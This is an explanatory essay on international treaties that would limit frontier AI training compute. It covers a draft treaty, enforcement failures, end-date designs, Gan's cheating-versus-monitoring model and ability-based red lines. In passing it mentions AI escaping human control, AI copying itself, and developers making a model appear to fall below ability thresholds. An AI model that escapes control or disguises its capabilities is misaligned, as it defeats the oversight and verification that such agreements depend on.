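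The boundary between general and applied research is another weakness. A faster way to train a model that reads X-rays might also speed up the training of language models. The division would have to decide such cases individually, so the agreement would depend on officials' judgement as well as a number. The closest American precedent is the 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it. Whether that law is compatible with free speech remains unsettled. The government dropped a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule.

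Tracking researchers and centralising chips could also help an authoritarian government. The drafters accept this risk but think the present course is riskier, because a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their argument persuades only readers who already think superintelligence is likely and near, since others would be accepting surveillance to avoid a danger they doubt.

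Barnett, a co-author of the draft, later described how research restrictions could fail. Researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, governments might keep inspectors out of secret programmes, and rules aimed at people would have much less effect if AI systems could do the research themselves. The draft allows existing models to keep running, on the assumption, made in August 2025, that they could not speed up research enough to matter. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. This makes the draft's assumption much less reliable.

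### When enforcement breaks down

Barnett argues that a compute limit works only while dangerous models require large clusters that governments can monitor and any model trained below the limit is harmless. Algorithmic progress first makes it possible to train dangerous models below the limit, and governments can respond by lowering it. Later, small unmonitored clusters are enough to train such models. At the extreme, a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, and no compute limit would be enforceable.

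Training spread over many small clusters would break the first condition sooner. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the number of chips allowed, or ask internet companies to look for suspicious traffic. Each measure would be more intrusive than the last, and a capable opponent might get around it.

Governments would find a dangerous model harder to control once someone had trained it. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips could run the finished model. The files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and developers make many copies while training. A government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Tonnage limits remained useful even after navies had built ships above them, because a battleship could not be copied.

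Barnett finds no clear sign by which governments could tell that enforcement was about to fail. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how to turn a test score into a level of risk. He therefore recommends acting early by tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor their use. These steps would keep a future limit possible without imposing one now. The argument for acting early does not settle which number to choose, and a government that doubts the danger would still have to weigh the costs.

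### Agreements with an end date

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how the parties to a compute limit would know when to relax it. He reviewed several arms and environmental agreements and found none that listed conditions for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions for ending dealt mainly with states that wanted to leave.

He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke models this two-stage approach on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties first committed themselves to research,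 but under his proposal the parties would accept binding limits from the start.

Finke's limit would rise because the parties had become better prepared, whereas the 1936 escalator clause allowed limits to rise when an outsider broke them. Finke instead treats a rival's progress as a reason to withdraw, with only four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond before an outsider finished building one. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make the departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters. A state that expected to need to withdraw would find Finke's terms easier to accept, but they would protect its partners much less.

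If the limit had a fixed end date, developers who expected it to lapse could spend the final years preparing to exceed it, as Japan did when it planned warships for completion in 1937, just after the naval limits ended. If the limit instead rose after several years without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep it in place could cause an incident. A council of experts could judge safety directly, but governments might not accept its view of which risks mattered most.

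### Gan's shrinking response time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, suggests that an agreement can become harder to keep even if both sides obey it and algorithms do not improve. In its model, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop improving their AI but continue to add chips. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it catches up in 12 months. If it waits two years, it has far more computing power and catches up in less than six months, so the leader has less time to discover the breach and respond.

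The model gives each country 2.5 units of value if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it is not caught in time and 1.0, the same as in a race, if it is. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. Compliance is worth at least as much once *p* reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

Inspectors must monitor more intensively when they have less time to detect a violation. If they would detect one at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of detecting it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A 32 per cent chance requires *m* = 0.383 / *w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 units it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

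| Month of the pause | Time for follower to catch up | Share of the gain spent on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 57% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 80% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 97% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 120% |

Deterring cheating cancels out the whole gain when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating but would no longer find it worthwhile.

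Gan chose the values and monitoring cost as illustrations, and changing them greatly shifts the date when cooperation ends. Halving the cost extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months and the agreement never works at the original cost. If chip capacity doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation lasts until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, it lasts until month 25.5.

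The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the leader's response time for its own breach stays fixed at 12 months. It counts being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss, although in the same calculations the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The direction of the effect is more robust, because in every version Gan tested that started with some response time, less remained after two years.

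This applies to Finke's five-year term and to a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. Either would need cheaper monitoring, better terms or slower growth in computing power than in Gan's main example. In the model, the response time shrinks only because computing power grows, so a cap on chip production would address the cause. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues include such a cap. New START had a similar weakness because each side's missiles had room for more warheads.

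### Limits on abilities

Some proposals would limit what a model can do instead of how much compute is used to train it. A treaty might prohibit AI that can copy itself without human help, carry out cyberattacks above a certain level or do a large share of today's office work. Finke points out that such a limit would not need relaxing as algorithms improved, because it would describe the danger directly. But nobody has yet defined levels of ability precisely enough to stop a developer from making a model appear to fall below them. Developers must also train a model before they can test it, and by then they may have made copies that inspectors cannot trace.

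In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments, for AI that can do AI research. The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines would help, and even supporters saw problems.

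One objection to red lines, as a forecasting researcher put it, was that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes what people fear but is hard to measure, while a score on a particular test is easy to measure but may not capture it. Others worried that governments would set lines too early and block useful work, or too late to matter. One company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare".

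Almost all the interviewees favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. They suggested that companies report their progress in automating research and reveal more about models they use only internally. Reporting would show governments when a limit was needed, but it would not by itself prevent anyone from exceeding it.

The sample was small and not random. The researchers invited 182 people, and one researcher alone developed the categories used to analyse the answers. The interviews concerned red lines based on abilities, so they are only indirect evidence about compute thresholds. But compute thresholds have the same trade-off in a stronger form, because an operation count is very precise and a poor measure of what a model can do. One former company researcher thought simplicity was also the advantage of a red line, and called it "the dumbest possible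 supervisor but the most trustworthy".

### Limits on chips and total bans

A limit on clusters has some of the strengths of counting silos in 1972. Chips are physical objects with few manufacturers, and inspectors can count them without reading a developer's code. Unlike a limit on training, a cluster limit also restricts how fast someone can run a model. But governments would have to allow large clusters for ordinary AI services, and inspectors would then need to tell permitted work from forbidden training on the same machines.

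The simplest solution would be to eliminate AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would leave others plenty of time to intervene. They rejected the idea because it would also end useful services, and because they think governments can monitor chips well enough. Their draft still allows the Executive Council to limit annual production.

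A ban on superintelligence itself has more public support. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for such a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it. In Schelling's terms, a limit of zero stands out more than 10²⁴. But a superintelligence would be harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion, and a developer could create one before anyone realised. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test for that ability.

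Scher and colleagues therefore link their ban on superintelligence to numerical training limits. Their first article forbids creating it by any means, and their definitions treat any unauthorised development that exceeds the limits as an attempt to create it. Like the general purpose criterion for chemicals, the draft prohibits such development unless an exception applies, so inspectors who found a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would not have to prove its purpose.
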